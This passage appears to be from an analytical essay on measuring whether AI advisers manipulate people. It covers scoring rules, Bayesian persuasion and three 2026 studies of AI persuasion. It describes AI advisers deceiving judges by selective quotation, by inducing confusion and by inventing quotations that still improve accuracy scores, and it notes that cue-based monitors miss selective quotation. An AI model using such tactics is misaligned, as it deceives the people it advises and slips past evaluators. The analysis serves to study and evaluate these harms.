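In the third case, the adviser describes everything in the report about the missing gravel and nothing about the deck. The judge correctly concludes that the river closed the bridge. Researchers then ask whether the deck had ever cracked. It had, but she assumes the adviser would have mentioned it, so her credence in the correct answer falls from 50% to 20%. Her total Brier penalty for the two questions rises from 0.50 to 0.65, although her penalty for the first question falls almost to zero. Few experiments ask a second, related question, so few could detect this effect.

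Tarsney gives a similar example of a car manufacturer that advertises a safety award and omits a competitor's award from a more credible organisation. As a remedy, Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 to require truthful answers from AI systems and let users ask whether a day of independent research would change their minds. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough. People often can't question an advertisement or a political message, and a capable AI might discourage them from asking the right question or answer it misleadingly without saying anything clearly false.

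#### From confident error to a shrug

When a judge's confidence in the wrong answer falls from 90% to 50%, her Brier penalty falls from 0.81 to 0.25 and her log score improves by 2.3 bits. An adviser can produce this gain by confusing her, without teaching her anything about the bridge. The encyclopedia's examples of manipulation include making someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice (gaslighting).

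This method can help judges who were wrong more than it harms judges who were right. Moving a judge from 90% to 50% confidence in her answer raises her penalty by 0.24 if she was right and lowers it by 0.56 if she was wrong. If all the judges start at 90% confidence, confusing them in this way lowers their average penalty whenever fewer than 70% of them were right. If 60% were right, for example, the average would fall from 0.33 to 0.25.

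The two parts of the Brier score show how this happens. The judges' calibration error falls from 0.09 to zero because they are no longer overconfident. They also lose 0.01 of resolution, which was all the information their answers contained. The score improves by 0.08, but a supervisor who could previously have used the judges' answers to choose correctly 60% of the time now gets no help from them.

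An adviser could also cause the same change legitimately, by showing the judge good evidence that people who feel 90% sure about such questions are right only 60% of the time. The judge would then have learned something about her own reliability, though she should lower her confidence to 60% rather than 50%.

### When honest evidence misleads

A fall in accuracy doesn't show that an influence was illegitimate either. Suppose the adviser has found a real letter from 1931 in which an engineer blames the deck. The adviser has no reason to doubt the letter and shows the judge all of it. The engineer was mistaken, and the judge's credence in A falls from 50% to 20%.

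If engineers' letters of this kind are right 80% of the time, she has responded exactly as she should. A judge who always puts 80% confidence in such letters has an expected Brier penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 without them. One judge in five still ends up with a worse score, but that judge would have no complaint against the adviser.

Tarsney's definition seems to count showing her the letter as deceptive, because it leads her away from the belief she would hold if she had all the information. That sounds harsh for an honest adviser, but it makes more sense given his purpose, which is to set a strict standard for AI systems based on their effects on people. He doesn't want the standard to depend on what an AI system believes or intends, because people disagree about whether it has beliefs and intentions, and a system that persuades people to buy a harmful product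 is dangerous whether or not it has them.

Accounts that treat manipulation as trickery usually depend on intentions. Some say a manipulator must try to induce a belief or emotion that she regards as faulty, while others say it must really be faulty. On the first view, the honest adviser isn't a manipulator, but an adviser who tries to lie and accidentally tells the truth is. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that the trickery criterion works for people who deliberately use AI to manipulate, but is less suitable when someone does so unwittingly or when the manipulation emerges without anyone intending it. The paper suggests that the risk from unintended manipulation may be much greater.

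### Judging a policy of influence

The obvious reply to these cases is to judge an adviser by whether its general policy improves people's scores across all the questions, answers and judges it might meet, not by a single result. The engineer's letter then counts in the honest adviser's favour, because showing people such letters helps on average. The adviser who could persuade people of either answer doesn't improve scores overall if it defends each equally often. Including the question about the deck exposes the selective adviser.

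This is a real improvement, but some policies with good average scores still look illegitimate.

#### Lying for the truth

Suppose an adviser is right about 95% of questions and invents a quotation to support whatever answer it believes. Each invented quotation raises the judge's confidence in that answer from 50% to 90%. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.05, well below the 0.16 she could expect from the honest adviser with the letters. Developers who compared the two advisers by their listeners' scores would therefore choose the one that invents quotations.

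Checking quotations would catch this adviser, but the check enforces a rule about conduct and is not part of the score. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) holds that deception always circumvents a person's rational decision-making and so harms her through the process itself. On that view, the adviser's deception is harmful despite the 95% success rate.

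#### An honest investigation designed to convict

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example in which nobody lies and the judge makes no mistakes. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and is legally required to report the full outcome. The judge knows which kind he chose.

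The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the guilty 30% if the investigation is complete. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. The judge is then exactly 50% sure that an incriminated defendant is guilty, which makes convicting as good as acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in this case, so she convicts all 60 even though she knows that only 30 are guilty.

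Her accuracy doesn't change. She was right about 70 defendants when she acquitted everyone, and she is right about 70 now. But her Brier score improves. A judge who updates correctly has credences that average out to her starting credence *p*, and her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) − the variance of her credence after the report.

Here *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21. Her credence in guilt is 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in 60%. The variance of her credence is therefore 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, and her expected penalty falls to 0.15. A variance can't be negative, so any informative report improves the expected score of such a judge, whatever its designer wanted. The first premise of the argument therefore holds for every honest but self-serving investigation.

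Whether the prosecutor manipulated the judge is debatable. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, and he hid nothing. But she would have preferred the complete investigation, which would have cut her penalty to zero. The prosecutor reduced it by 0.06 out of a possible 0.21, or 29%. An accuracy gain measured against having no adviser leaves out the comparison with a complete investigation.

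A judge would have less protection with most AI advisers than with this prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't conceal any result he gets, and that the judge knows which tests he ran. An adviser meets neither condition if it reads the whole inspection report before choosing what to quote and doesn't mention what it left out.

#### Influence that no belief score records

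A policy can also raise the average score while harming some people. An adviser might improve most people's scores a little while exploiting a few who are lonely or frightened.

Some influences don't change any factual belief. The encyclopedia cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if a surgeon says it has a 90% survival rate than if she says it has a 10% fatality rate. The two statements contain the same information, so a patient who understood both would report the same credence after hearing either one and get the same score. People also influence each other by nagging, sulking and applying peer pressure, often openly and without causing any false belief. A judge who agrees with an adviser just to end an unpleasant conversation may have been manipulated even if her real credence didn't change.

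Researchers therefore need evidence besides the judge's score to decide whether an influence is legitimate. Three studies from 2026 look for that evidence in different places.

### Rhetoric with the facts held constant

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University tested whether changing how one side argues can change a verdict when the facts stay the same. They generated an ordinary debate about each of four detective stories, then wrote 64 altered versions in which one side used one of four rhetorical techniques that exploit known biases in human judgment. Half of the alterations helped the side accusing the real culprit, and half helped the side accusing an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

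Let *Y* be 1 if a participant chose side A and 0 otherwise, and let *X* be 1 if side A used a technique, −1 if side B did, and 0 if neither did. The researchers fitted the model

logit P(*Y* = 1) = *α* + *βX*,

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. They measured the shift as half the difference between side A's predicted share of verdicts when it used a technique and its share when its opponent did. The result was 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). If two sides would otherwise each win half of the verdicts, a side with a technique would win about 59%. Moving the technique to its opponent would change about 17 verdicts in 100.

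The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant, because only a fraction of the participants saw each technique, and there was no evidence that some worked better than others. The finding that the techniques moved people therefore applies only to the set as a whole.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this shift because the techniques helped each side equally often. Using them only for the correct side would have raised accuracy by about 9 points, which would have been an experimental version of the fabricated quotation.

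The study also has some evidence about whether judges would endorse the influence if they noticed it. Of the 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used a technique, only 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the other participants (p = .014). People who noticed may have discounted what they heard. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Randomly warning some judges before the debate would separate these explanations, though a warning might also make them distrust fair arguments.

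Participants' explanations also give some indication of how they reached their verdicts. Those who mentioned physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. This doesn't show that attending to physical evidence made them more accurate, since the evidence may have pointed more clearly to the culprit in the easier stories.

#### What the standard assumes

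The study treats a verdict as suspect if it changes when only the presentation changes. That is reasonable when the techniques are designed to exploit biases, but presentation can also help people understand an argument, and a clearer speech may deserve to win more votes. One of the techniques also added a supporting reason, so participants who saw it may have responded partly to substance.

The setup may have made the techniques look more powerful than they would be in a live debate. The researchers altered one side's speeches but kept the other side's from the ordinary debate, so the opponent could not point out the manipulation. The researchers had also selected manipulations that moved at least one AI judge, and they instructed the debaters to use them. The 8.6-point shift shows that people can be susceptible, but not how often AI debaters would learn such techniques in training or how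 well the techniques would work against an opponent who replied to them.

The researchers also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the other side did. However, the same side always opened within each story, so this compares two stories with two others. That is too few to separate the advantage of speaking first from that of having the easier case.

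If speaking first does help, every debate gives one side that advantage, because someone has to go first. Exploiting the advantage isn't harmless just because it is unavoidable. The encyclopedia compares this to a man on a crowded train who can't help bumping into other passengers and uses that as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door. A designer who always let the favoured side speak first would be doing something similar, but one who chose the order at random would not.

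### Comparison with deliberative polls

Political opinions have no answer key, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll, a process that many people consider fair, as its standard. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views. The citizens then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and state their views again. If conversations with an AI change people's views in the same way, that is some reason to think the AI's influence is acceptable.

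The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as voting rules, energy, taxes and the design of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

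For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. These changes were positively associated for the questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). People who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the association seems to come from discussing the topic and not just from using a chatbot.

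People's opinions moved closer together in the deliberative polls but not after the AI conversations. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of their views fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by 0.10 or 0.11 with the AI. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed with the AI (an increase of 0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that people may hear what they want to hear from models, while fellow citizens are more likely to disagree with them, but they didn't test this. The rise in the spread after the AI conversations was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so there is stronger evidence that the AI failed to bring people's views together than that it drove them apart.

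#### What the standard assumes

Using deliberative polls in this way assumes that people can agree on a fair process when they can't agree on the right answer. The organisers still have to choose what goes in the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this without some bias. They also note that the idea comes from Western liberal democracy, that all their data are American, and that old polls go out of date. They left out immigration, for example, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

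A more basic weakness is that the researchers call the benchmark procedural but use it to compare results. A deliberative poll's authority may come from how participants change their minds. An AI that moved people in the same direction by frightening or flattering them would match the poll's results without sharing the features that made those results respectable. The researchers acknowledge that matching results don't imply matching mechanisms, and they advise against training models to score well on the benchmark.

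The measure of agreement can also miss bias, because a correlation between two sets of changes doesn't depend on their average size. If an AI moved people on every proposal by the same amount as a poll had, plus half a point towards its developer's preferred answer, the correlation would still be perfect. Researchers would have to compare the sizes of the changes to detect the bias.

Matching a poll isn't always desirable, either, because a model may rightly move people the other way by giving them an important fact that the poll's briefing materials left out. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating each large difference, and looking most closely at those that would profit the company that made the model.

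### Conduct measured apart from its effect

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured how an AI tried to influence people separately from whether it succeeded. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They say it always causes process harm, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to deliberate, but causes outcome harm only if it also changes the person's beliefs or behaviour in a way that is bad for them. A fabricated quotation that leads someone to a true belief would cause process harm but possibly not outcome harm.

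Researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. In two of the three conditions, participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one of these conditions and not to deceive or invent anything in the other. In the third condition, participants read information cards that also favoured one side. Participants rated their beliefs before and after, and could then act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

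To measure conduct, the researchers had a language model check each of Gemini's messages in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. The model found at least one cue in 30.3% of messages when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the hidden goal.

Although the two versions of the AI behaved very differently, their results were similar. In the policy experiments, both did better than the cards on three of the four outcomes, and neither was significantly better than the other. In other experiments, however, instructions to manipulate led more people to strengthen their existing view of an investment and more people to switch their preferred supplement.

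People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. But the researchers didn't assign these cues at random. An AI may resort to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped. The researchers also didn't correct these correlations for the number of tests.

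#### What the standard assumes

Unlike measuring accuracy or running a deliberative poll, measuring conduct lets developers check a model's messages before its release, on any subject, without knowing the right answer. It also counts a failed attempt to manipulate someone as a fault, which an outcome measure would miss. The EU's AI Act is narrower and prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

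The weakness is that researchers have to decide in advance which tactics are manipulative, even though the same tactic can be fair in one conversation and unfair in another. According to the encyclopedia, graphic pictures of the effects of smoking don't seem manipulative, although they work partly through fear, and making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if she plans to do something seriously wrong. A cue detector could flag an honest warning about a dangerous supplement as manipulative.

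The study's outcome measure also doesn't separate changes that came from good arguments from those that came from manipulation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it persuasive efficacy. They couldn't ethically cause real harm, so they invented the investment funds and supplements, and they didn't measure whether anyone ended up with worse beliefs.

A list of cues can also miss selective quotation, the most ordinary way to mislead a judge. A consultant that calmly quoted the line about the crack in the Harrow bridge's deck but left out the repair would score zero on all eight cues.
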